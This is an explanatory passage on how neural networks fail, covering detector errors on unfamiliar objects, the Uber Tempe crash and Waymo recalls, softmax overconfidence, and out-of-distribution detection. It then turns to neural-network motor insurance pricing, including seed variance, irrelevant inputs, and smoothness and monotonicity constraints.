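A driver would steer around an object they couldn't name, but the software can lose an unfamiliar object at any of these steps. Suppose there is a mattress on the road and the detector has no category for mattresses. It might give the box around the mattress 0.35 for "couch", 0.30 for "bed" and less for everything else. All of these scores are below the 0.5 threshold, so the output is the same as for an empty road. With a lower threshold, the detector would report the mattress, but also many objects that aren't there. If the score for "couch" were 0.6, the detector would report a couch, and the planning software would have to handle a couch on a motorway. If the label kept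 changing, the tracker might treat the mattress as a series of new objects with no past positions.

### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into many positions in a picture of a living room. They ran one of the best detectors of the time on each version. In several, the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also no longer found a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

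To measure this, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels and compared the detections before and after. They scored each position by adding up the overlaps between matching boxes and dividing by the number of objects. If one of two objects in a picture was no longer detected and the other's box stayed the same, the score would be 1/2. The score fell below 0.5 in 20.6% of positions.

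Most of that is unsurprising, because a pasted elephant hides whatever is behind it. When the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the share with a large disturbance fell to 4.5%. Small shifts in the boxes were much more common.

A second experiment helps explain how a distant object can affect a detector's label. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When the researchers also blacked out the parts of the box that weren't cat, the label changed to "cat", and when they then added random noise outside the box, it changed to "dog". The detector's measurements always include some background because the box is rectangular, and they also draw on pixels from well beyond the box.

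Non-maximum suppression may spread the errors further. Suppose the boxes for a couch and a chair overlap, and the software normally deletes the chair's box because the couch's box has a higher score. If an elephant hides part of the couch and lowers its score enough, the chair's box is kept and may then suppress another box far from the elephant.

Pasting leaves sharp edges that no camera would produce, and few training photographs show an elephant next to a bookshelf. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the odd combinations by copying an object to another place in the same photograph, but detectors still made errors, such as labelling the foot of a cow near a television as a remote control. The sharp edges remained, so the experiment doesn't show how often a detector would make such mistakes on untouched photographs. People can still recognise an object that is out of context, although they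 take longer.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights, and used a program to draw each one at any angle and distance against a plain background. In ordinary views, Google's Inception-v3 classified 83% of the drawings correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so the drawings were realistic enough for the test. In random poses, its accuracy on the typical object was 3.09%.

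That figure doesn't predict performance on a road, because the random poses included ones rarely seen there, such as upside-down buses. Many of the poses also put the object far from the camera, where it looked very small. In a second, more relevant test, the researchers started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. Typically, the smallest change they found that caused an error was a tilt of about 8 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels.

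The classifier was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median confidence of 21% for wrong answers and 41% for right ones. But for every object, the researchers could still collect 1,350 poses that it misclassified with at least 90% confidence. Nearly all of these poses also fooled two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. YOLOv3, trained on COCO, misclassified 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects that appear in both datasets.

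Adding odd poses to the training data helped much more with the objects used in training than with new ones. A classifier's error rate on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The classifier had apparently learned how particular objects look in odd poses, such as one school bus upside down, but little about how other objects in the same category look in those poses.

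ImageNet-A, another test set, consists of unaltered photographs that an existing classifier got wrong. Portside mentions a mushroom that a classifier mistook for a pretzel and a dragonfly that it mistook for a manhole cover. Low scores on ImageNet-A partly reflect how its images were selected, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they fail.

ObjectNet avoids this problem because nobody selected its pictures for being difficult. People photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the object's angle, the background and the viewpoint, so a chair might be lying on its side. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet still lost a large part of their accuracy on ObjectNet, which suggests that they had depended on the way people usually photograph things. Models trained on far larger collections of web pictures have since recovered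 much of the loss on both tests.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour.

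| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
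| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing labels were perception errors, but they mainly caused harm by disrupting the software's predictions of movement. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software assigned each category an assumed goal. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as an object that had only just appeared. When the label briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel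 to the car.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a planning rule delayed its response further. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and it wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

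A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software settled on "bicycle", could have narrowly prevented the crash. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that over 1.4 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and would have travelled further than that before the brakes reached their limit.

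Other safeguards failed as well. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

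Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. Uber ran a newer version on the recorded sensor data and reported that it identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers had already studied in detail. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the past positions helped.

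### Waymo's recalls

In Phoenix in December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup wasn't moving in the direction it was facing. The company recalled the software in early 2024. For a driverless car, a recall often means a software update. Later recalls dealt with a utility pole, gates and chains across roads, and stopped school buses.

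In June 2026 Waymo recalled over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways (Dent, 2026). *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) describes cars driving past signs that showed a ramp was closed. According to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), this happened in San Francisco and Phoenix, and the software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways.

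The problem came back five months later. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways in November. Three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

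Days later Waymo filed two more recalls. They cover 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall addresses cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other addresses cars that don't stay stopped when a police officer signals by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed and is keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

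These cases are harder to classify than the pickup truck. Cones are familiar objects, and a detector could find every one while the rest of the software failed to infer that the lane was closed. The mistake would then be in interpreting the scene, between perception and planning, as it would with the truck loaded with stop signs. The description of the hand-signal cases suggests that the cars stopped at first, so at least some may have detected the officer and then decided wrongly when to go.

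A list of recalls can make self-driving cars seem more dangerous than they are. Waymo's published comparisons put its cars' rate of injury crashes per mile well below that of human drivers in the same cities. These comparisons can mislead if the human drivers used different kinds of roads or if one side reports minor collisions more completely, and Waymo has an interest in the outcome. Still, self-driving software removes some causes of crashes, such as drunkenness and watching television at the wheel.

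Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, the chance that a fleet with the same death rate would have none in *m* million miles is e^(−m/100). This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about that far without a death before there was strong evidence that its death rate was lower than theirs.

Self-driving cars can also have a good crash record and still make absurd mistakes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries into closed lanes, so they don't raise its crash rate, but the same error would be serious if workers were in the lane.

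### Why high confidence gives no warning

Software could slow a car down for strange objects, as drivers do, if its confidence fell on inputs unlike its training data. In many networks, confidence rises on such inputs instead.

The usual way to turn a network's scores into probabilities is a formula called *softmax*. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose there are two categories, with scores of 2a and a. The confidence in the first is

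e^(2a) / (e^(2a) + e^a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

For a = 1 this is 73%, for a = 5 it is 99.3%, and for a = 10 it is 99.995%. Although one score is always twice the other, making both larger turns a mild preference into near certainty.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in most standard networks. A *ReLU* is the common unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take any input and multiply all its values by a growing number a. Some units switch on or off along the way, but there are only finitely many combinations of units that are on. The inputs that share a combination form a region without dents, so a straight line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Beyond some point, therefore, no more units switch, and each score becomes a straight-line function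 of a:

score for category k = (slope of k) × a + constant.

The score of the category with the steepest slope keeps increasing relative to the others, so its confidence approaches 100% even though the input has not become better evidence for that category. For example, the scores 2a and a have slopes of 2 and 1 and no constants. The proof requires the steepest slope to be unique, which is almost always true.

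The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range and can't be increased indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps. They took pictures of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then cut any out-of-range values back to the nearest permitted value to produce valid pictures. Both networks were still more than 95% confident on about 99% of them.

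The same networks were also overconfident on real pictures of things they had not been trained to recognize. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant called the *temperature*. This can help on ordinary inputs, but inputs far enough from the data still get very high confidence. With a temperature of 10, the network reaches 99.995% confidence at a = 100 instead of a = 10. Letting the network decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help with these inputs either, because its confidence on them is high.

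Some models avoid this behaviour. In the radial basis function networks that resisted some of the attacks on handwritten digits, predictions approach an even split among the categories far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed category can stop an ordinary network from becoming arbitrarily confident far from the data, because the added category dominates there.

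Hein and colleagues changed the training instead. They filled half of each training batch with noise, altered it to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to have low confidence on it. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other categories, its average confidence stayed at 76%. The training had lowered confidence on pictures that looked very different from the training data, but not on unfamiliar objects in ordinary-looking photographs, which are what a car is likely to encounter.

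### Can software detect the unfamiliar?

*Out-of-distribution detection* flags inputs unlike the training data. One main approach flags an input when the network's confidence is low. The other flags it when the network's internal values, usually in its second-to-last layer, are far from those for the training pictures.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both approaches are mistaken in principle. Low confidence means that the network doesn't clearly favour one of its categories. This can happen with an ordinary picture, such as one that shows two objects, and may not happen with a strange one. A network that only tells cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

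Detecting unusual objects from a network's internal measurements fails for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its measurements of the two were almost the same. A detector based on distance had an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, and a better way of measuring distance could not recover a difference missing from the measurements.

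Larger networks have the problem too. The researchers tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set each confidence-based alarm to let through 95% of ordinary pictures. On average, the alarms also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a car meets 10,000 objects and ten of them are of an unfamiliar kind. An alarm with these error rates would go off for about 500 ordinary objects and four unfamiliar ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be unbearable and possibly dangerous. Uber added its one-second delay because it feared false alarms like these.

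Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- **Training on unfamiliar examples.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a set of unrelated pictures improved detection on most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar things, such as noisy ones.
- **An "anything else" category.** One network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
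- **Measuring disagreement.** Several networks trained separately may disagree about a strange input. But the more ordinary data they have, the less they disagree about anything, so the alarm can get *worse* as the training set grows.
- **Scale.** Larger networks trained on more pictures do better. Even so, the biggest one in the study left more than 5% of error that no alarm based on its internal measurements could remove.

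A different idea is to model what ordinary pictures look like and flag anything improbable. But whether a picture x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

(how probable x is among unfamiliar pictures) / (how probable x is among ordinary ones),

and such a model supplies only the bottom half. In one of the experiments, a model that fitted the ordinary data better was worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

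The argument is strongest when a new category resembles one in the training data, such as dogs for a network trained on cats. It is weaker for pictures that look nothing like the training data, where the alarms often do much better than chance. These results do not show that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed, since even an unreliable alarm can be useful if the response is mild, such as a car slowing slightly or giving more weight to its lidar. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, offer some indirect support for the criticism. They measured how differently three networks process different categories, and found that the differences shrank sharply when paintings, cartoons and other stylised pictures replaced the photographs. They suggest that reliable detection may need a change in training, not just a new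 way to score a finished network.

Newer detectors are not limited to a fixed list of categories. An *open-vocabulary* detector learns from pictures paired with text. It represents a box in a picture and a written phrase as lists of numbers, and scores the box by how closely the two lists match. An engineer can therefore add "mattress" by typing the word, without collecting and labelling photographs of mattresses. An object that has a name is now much less likely to lack a category, but somebody still has to think of the word, or choose a broad phrase such as "object on the road" and hope that it matches. The detector also still discards boxes that score below a threshold, so it can miss a mattress in an odd position.

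Even perfect detection of unfamiliar objects wouldn't determine how a car should respond to them. Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't just reject an object it doesn't recognise, because it has to estimate at least some of the object's properties to avoid it. Uber's software had a category for unknown objects. It put the woman in Tempe in that category several times, and each time it treated her as stationary.

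## From 2018: neural networks in insurance pricing

From about 2018, actuaries tested neural networks as replacements for the generalized linear model (GLM), or as extensions of it, and found that they predicted claims slightly better. They also found that a driver's price could depend on things that should make no difference, including the random numbers used at the start of training. This happened even though pricing looks like a safe use for a deep network, since the model receives the same short list of inputs for every driver, while a self-driving car can encounter almost anything on the road.

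### What insurers hoped to gain

Richman and von Rummell (2019) list the benefits actuaries had typically found in deep learning: more accurate predictions for individual policies, more detailed results, and the ability to use new types of data, such as telematics, which records how a customer drives.

A network can also find interactions by itself, such as an extra risk for beginners in cities, whereas an actuary has to add each one to a GLM by hand. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs, and an actuary will probably check only some of them.

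Actuaries didn't have to abandon the GLM entirely to use neural networks. In *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, Richman and Wüthrich (2024) stress how closely the two are related. The last layer of a pricing network is itself a GLM, and its inputs are measurements that the earlier layers learned to make.

Even a small gain in accuracy can matter commercially. Suppose half of all drivers cost €400 a year in claims and half cost €600. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone €500. If a competitor can tell them apart and charges €400 and €600, the cheaper drivers will move to the competitor. The first insurer keeps the expensive ones and loses €100 a year on each.

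In 2020 the same two researchers, Ronald Richman and Mario Wüthrich, measured the gain on a public set of about 678,000 French motor policies. They trained each model on 90% of the policies and tested it on the rest. For a policy with N claims and a prediction of μ, the loss was

2 × [μ − N + N ln(N/μ)],

where the last term is zero if there are no claims. If a model correctly predicts 0.1 claims for a year, a year without a claim still adds 0.2 to the loss, and a year with one claim adds 2.8. Even a perfect model would therefore have a large loss, because claims are mostly a matter of luck. These are the average losses on the test policies, multiplied by 100:

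| Model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| The same prediction for everyone | 33.86 |
| GLM | 32.17 |
| Boosted decision trees | 31.47 |
| A single network (average of 400) | 31.48 |
| The 400 networks' predictions averaged | 31.27 |

Compared with predicting the same value for everyone, the GLM reduces the loss by 5.0% and a single network reduces it by 7.0%. The network's improvement over the GLM is real, but boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, do just as well. An actuary can also close some of the gap by adding the right interactions to the GLM.

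A neural network can make better predictions for individual drivers and still get the total number of claims wrong. Developers usually stop training a network early, before it starts to memorise its training data, and at that point its predictions may add up to too many or too few claims. An insurer could then collect too little money, even if it ranks its customers well. Richman and Wüthrich added a step to correct this.

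### Four hundred networks, four hundred prices

The 400 networks in the table had the same design, with three hidden layers and 792 weights, and learned from the same policies. They differed only in the random seed, which here also determined the tenth of the training policies that the software set aside to decide when to stop training.

The networks performed similarly on the test as a whole. Their losses had a standard deviation of 0.06, while the average network's loss differed from the GLM's by 0.69. An insurer that trained any one of them would probably have been satisfied with it.

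The networks disagreed much more about individual drivers. Richman and Wüthrich took each of the 67,801 test policies and divided the standard deviation of its 400 predictions by their average. This ratio was below 0.2 for 73% of the policies. Suppose a driver's average quote is €500 and the ratio is 0.2. If the quotes follow a bell curve, about a third of the networks will quote less than €400 or more than €600. The driver's price then depends partly on the random seed used to train the network. This is underspecification again, but here the models differ on ordinary customers from the same source as the training data.

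The ratio was above 0.4 for 1,423 policies, about 2% of the total, and above 1 for 11 of them. Of these policies, 1,163 were for cars less than a year old, mostly of a single brand. New cars in the data have a very different claim rate from other cars. The researchers suspected that many of them were rental cars, but the data set doesn't include that information.

A GLM gives the same prices each time it is fitted to the same data, but that doesn't make them more certain. With a different sample of policies, the factor for new cars would have been different, and the price for an unusual car could have changed considerably. Retraining a network with different seeds reveals some of this uncertainty and can help an actuary decide which policies to investigate. An insurer that trains one network and uses its prices directly won't see how much they vary between seeds, and its customers will pay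 the prices from that one seed.

### Premiums that jump or reverse

A driver who turns 41 expects to pay about the same as at 40. In a generalized linear model, an actuary can guarantee this by choosing a smooth curve for age or by adjusting the age factors by hand. A neural network has no separate age factor to adjust, because age affects the price through hundreds of weights that also handle the other inputs.

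For the 2024 study, Richman and Wüthrich trained ten networks on a corrected version of the French data and plotted how the average prediction changed with each input. The curves for the car's age, the area's population density and the bonus-malus score were rough. (The bonus-malus score falls after years without a claim and rises after claims.) Customers would have seen their prices jump as their cars aged or their scores changed. The curves for the driver's age and the car's power differed in shape between networks.

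The researchers also expected predicted claims to rise with the bonus-malus score, population density and engine power, but the prediction fell for one policy as density increased and for another as engine power increased. They had chosen these policies as among the worst cases, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are.

The cause is a shortage of data at particular values. Training fits a network to past claims, and if drivers aged 43 with a certain kind of car were unlucky in those years, a flexible model can raise the price for that age alone. The change might barely worsen the test score, because it affects so few policies. A person who knows about driving would see that 43-year-olds can't be much more dangerous than drivers aged 42 and 44.

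A reversal can be correct, however. Young drivers have more accidents than middle-aged ones, and the risk can rise again in old age, so the curve for the driver's age should be allowed to change direction. Richman and Wüthrich required only that this curve be smooth.

### Inputs that should not matter

An irrelevant input can affect the price by chance. The French training data contain 23,737 claims. Suppose an insurer tosses a coin for every policy and records the result as an input. Heads and tails will each have about 11,870 claims, and chance will typically make their claim rates differ by about 1.3%. A GLM that gives the coin one weight will therefore change the price by about that much. A network can combine the coin with other inputs, so it can also fit chance differences within small groups. In a group with 100 claims, a difference of 20% between heads and tails would be normal.

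Richman and Wüthrich simulated data with eight inputs, only six of which affected the outcome. The seventh had no effect and was unrelated to the other inputs, but the neural network's average prediction still changed with it. Penalizing rough curves did not solve the problem. They concluded that modelers should ideally remove irrelevant inputs before training.

Other inputs do predict claims but have no obvious connection with driving. In January 2018 the British newspaper *The Sun* reported that the insurer Admiral quoted drivers more if they gave a Hotmail address instead of a Gmail address. Admiral said that some email domains are associated with more accidents. If so, the email address improves the model's test accuracy, but a customer could get a lower price by opening a new email account without driving any differently.

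In 2021, researchers audited Italian car insurance by requesting quotes, mostly through a comparison website, for drivers who differed in only one detail. They found that birthplace and sex directly affected the price, despite rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could be charged €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

Neither case is known to involve a deep network. A GLM with a factor for email domain or birthplace would produce the same quotes, but somebody has to choose to include that factor. That choice may be harder to see in a network. Even if the insurer removes birthplace, the network may partly reconstruct it from a combination of other inputs, such as address and occupation.

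### A year of birth in the age box

In *How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable* (2023), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem, Yaron Singer describes a 40-year-old whose health insurer has recorded their birth year, 1983, as their age. A model that predicts who will go to hospital treats this person as nearly two thousand years old, and the insurer might refuse cover. Singer founded Robust Intelligence, a company that sells software to catch such errors. He says they happen all the time, but he gives no details of this case, so it is best treated as an illustration.

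The same slip in motor insurance shows how differently models can fail. Suppose a driver born in 1985 enters the year as an age.

**A GLM with one weight for age.** If the weight is −0.01, each extra year multiplies the premium by e^−0.01, or about 0.99. This is reasonable for real ages, since it makes a 60-year-old about a third cheaper than an 18-year-old. For an age of 1985, the factor is

e^(−0.01 × 1985) = e^−19.85 ≈ 0.000000002,

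and the insurance is practically free. With a weight of +0.01, a base premium of €500 would become more than €200 billion.

**A GLM with age bands.** Many insurers divide ages into bands, such as 18 to 20 and 21 to 25, and give each band its own factor. If an age of 1985 matches no band, the software rejects it. Otherwise it falls into the top band, and the driver pays the price for someone over, say, 80, which is wrong but not absurd.

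**A network.** Developers usually rescale inputs before training. If the average age is 45 and the standard deviation is 15, the network receives

(1985 − 45) / 15 ≈ 129,

which means 129 standard deviations above the average. Real drivers rarely go beyond 3 or 4. What happens next depends on the network's design. If it uses ReLU units, its output far from the data follows a straight line, as in the proof about image classifiers, so the price can become nearly zero or astronomically high. Richman and Wüthrich's 400 networks used a different unit, whose output can't go above 1 or below −1. Such units reach their limits and stay there, so the network may return a price that looks quite normal. That is the most dangerous result, because a price of €200 billion will stop the sale and a price of €430 won't.

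A classical model can therefore make a mistake as absurd as any network's. But anyone can work out from its formula what it will do with an age of 1985, whereas they would have to run a network to find out.

One line of code that rejects any age below 17 or above 110 prevents all three errors. But a range check can't catch a 45-year-old who types 54. It can also miss combinations that are impossible even though each value is allowed. In France it takes about 13 years without a claim to reach the best bonus-malus score, so no 18-year-old can have it. An insurer has to think of that case and write a separate rule for it.

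### Averaging many networks

The simplest remedy for the effect of the seed is to train many networks and charge the average of their prices. Richman and Wüthrich call this the *nagging predictor*, from "network" and "aggregating". If a driver's quotes have a ratio of standard deviation to average of c, the average of M networks has a ratio of

c / √M.

For a driver with c = 0.2, averaging 20 networks reduces the ratio to about 4.5%, and averaging 400 reduces it to 1%. For the 11 policies with c above 1, even 400 networks leave an uncertainty of 5% or more.

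Averaging also makes the predictions more accurate, because errors that differ between networks partly cancel. In the French data, it reduced the test loss from 31.48 to 31.27, and about 20 networks were enough for nearly all of that improvement. An insurer that looked only at the total loss would stop at about 20 networks, although some individual prices would still be unstable.

Keeping 400 networks is inconvenient because every quote has to pass through all of them and every update means retraining them. Richman and Wüthrich trained one more network to reproduce their average prediction. This is easier than learning from claims because the average prediction varies smoothly and doesn't include the random variation in individual claims. The new network's loss was 31.33, lower than the typical single network's and only slightly higher than the full average's. Its predictions differed most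 from the average for new cars, where the original networks' predictions had also differed from one another.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the networks share. If each network has learned to set a higher price for customers with a Hotmail address, their average price will be higher for those customers too.

### Penalties for rough or reversed curves

Richman and Wüthrich's ICEnet is a way of training a network to produce sensible curves. It makes copies of each policy in which only one input changes, such as the driver's age, and runs all the copies through the network. It then adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

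total loss = prediction loss + a × roughness + b × reversals.

The numbers a and b set how strong the penalties are, and the actuary can choose them separately for each input.

To measure roughness, the method takes differences between neighbouring predictions, then differences between those differences, and then does the same once more. Suppose the predictions for four successive ages are 0.10, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.13 claims a year. The steps are

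- first differences: 0.04, −0.05, 0.04
- second differences: −0.09, 0.09
- third difference: 0.18.

Squaring the last number gives 0.0324, and multiplying it by the strength of 10 that the researchers used for the driver's age gives a penalty of 0.324. This is larger than the average prediction loss of about 0.24, so it pushes training strongly toward removing the zigzag. The penalty is zero for predictions of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. It is also zero for a simple U-shaped curve, so young and old drivers can still pay more than middle-aged ones.

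The reversal penalty applies only to inputs whose effect has a known direction. If the prediction drops from 0.12 to 0.11 when the bonus-malus score gets worse, the 0.01 drop gives a penalty of 1 at a strength of 100.

The French data needed 383 altered copies of each policy, or about 234 million in all, but training took only about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 3 minutes for an ordinary network on a standard processor. The copies are needed only for training, so quotes take no longer than before.

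The curves became much smoother, rose where they should, and varied less from one seed to the next. The average test loss was 0.2388, compared with 0.2387 for the ordinary networks, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. (These losses are scaled differently from those in the table above.) With only the reversal penalty, the loss was 0.2385, so building in what actuaries already know may even have improved accuracy slightly. Removing roughness and reversals barely changed test accuracy, so the insurer could not have learned from test accuracy that they should be removed.

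Modelers have to choose the penalties carefully. When the researchers raised them all to 100,000, the loss rose to 0.2502 and several curves became almost flat. Even at the normal settings, the curve for the bonus-malus score was much flatter at the worst scores than in the ordinary networks. Few drivers in the data have such bad scores, so the steeper rise in the ordinary networks might have been partly noise, but an insurer that flattens the curve too much will undercharge its riskiest customers.

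A penalty can also impose a false assumption on a network. In the simulation, Richman and Wüthrich used a penalty to make the prediction always rise with an input whose true effect goes up and down. The network's average squared error on the test data increased from 1.029 to 1.134. The simulated outcomes contained random noise with an average squared error of 1, so no model could get much below 1, and the avoidable part of the error more than quadrupled.

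Finally, a penalty discourages reversals but doesn't rule them out. Training may still leave a small reversal in the network if it improves the predictions enough, so an insurer that has promised never to charge less for a worse record needs a stricter method.

### Networks with a guaranteed direction

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, get a guarantee by changing the design of the network. Each input has its own small network, which turns it into one number, and a few chosen pairs of inputs have one too. The model adds these numbers together:

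ln μ = base + s₁(driver's age) + s₂(age of car) + … + h(latitude, longitude) + …

This is the generalised additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, but with small neural networks to fit the curves. An actuary can print the curve for each input and a coloured map for each pair of inputs the model uses, and nothing else affects the price.

For an input with a known direction, such as the bonus-malus score, a row of points joined by straight lines replaces the small network. After each training step, the software checks whether any point is lower than the one before it and, if so, moves the points to the nearest values that never fall. For example, 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become

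0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5.

The lines between the points can't fall either, so a worse score never lowers the price for any driver, even one unlike those in the data.

The method also removes irrelevant inputs. It first trains ten additive networks with different seeds and measures how much each input's curve varies. It drops inputs whose curves are almost flat. It then tests the remaining inputs in pairs, and the actuary keeps the pairs that help most. In a simulation with ten inputs, two of them pure noise, the method discarded both noise inputs and kept the other eight.

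Laub and colleagues then used 163,212 Belgian motor policies. The procedure discarded four of the eleven inputs, including the driver's sex, and kept seven inputs and five pairs, so the finished model consists of just 12 curves and maps. Its test loss was 37.88, compared with 37.95 for an ordinary network and 38.03 for a GLM. (The measure differs from the one in the French study, so the figures can't be compared directly.)

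The additive network beat the GLM by only 0.4% and the ordinary network by only 0.2%, on a single split of the data into training and test policies. Another seed or split might change the order. The simulation also favoured the additive design, because the researchers had built the data from single inputs and pairs of inputs. But even if the additive network is only as accurate as the ordinary one, an insurer has little reason to accept a network that nobody can read, which supports Rudin's argument about tables with few, meaningful inputs.

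Because the design only adds up the effects of single inputs and pairs, it cannot exactly represent an effect that depends on three inputs together, such as powerful cars being dangerous only for young drivers in cities. Someone must also check the curves and maps for problems. For example, prices by latitude and longitude could be higher in neighbourhoods where many immigrants live, and the method would map them clearly without flagging a problem.

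The guarantee doesn't remove the effect of the seed, but an insurer can combine the remedies by averaging the curves of several additive networks. The result is still a set of curves, and averaging curves that never fall gives a curve that never falls either.

### Checking one input at a time

An insurer can test any finished model before selling policies priced with it, using the same procedure that ICEnet uses in training. The insurer takes a real policy, varies one input across its whole range while keeping the others fixed, and plots the predictions, then repeats this for other inputs and policies. For the French data, varying five inputs on all 67,801 test policies takes about 26 million predictions, which is little computation for a network with a few hundred weights.

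The average curve can hide reversals in individual predictions. Suppose that moving from the country to the city raises one driver's prediction from 0.05 to 0.06 and lowers another's from 0.06 to 0.05. The average stays at 0.055, so the curve is flat. Richman and Wüthrich therefore recommend looking at many individual policies. They scored every policy in the test set for roughness and for reversals, then plotted the worst ones.

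The same test can reveal whether the model uses an irrelevant input, since the price should not change when only the email address does. It can also show how the model handles an impossible age, such as 1985. If the insurer repeats the test on networks trained with different random seeds, it can see which prices are unstable. Nobody needs to understand the weights to run the test, and outsiders can run it too, as the researchers who collected the Italian quotes did.

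Testing a model by changing one input at a time has two weaknesses. It can create impossible customers, such as an 18-year-old with the best bonus-malus score, and a strange price for such a customer may not matter. It can also miss indirect effects. A model that doesn't use birthplace will pass a test that changes only birthplace, even if its prices are higher for immigrants because of where they live.

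### What supervisors require

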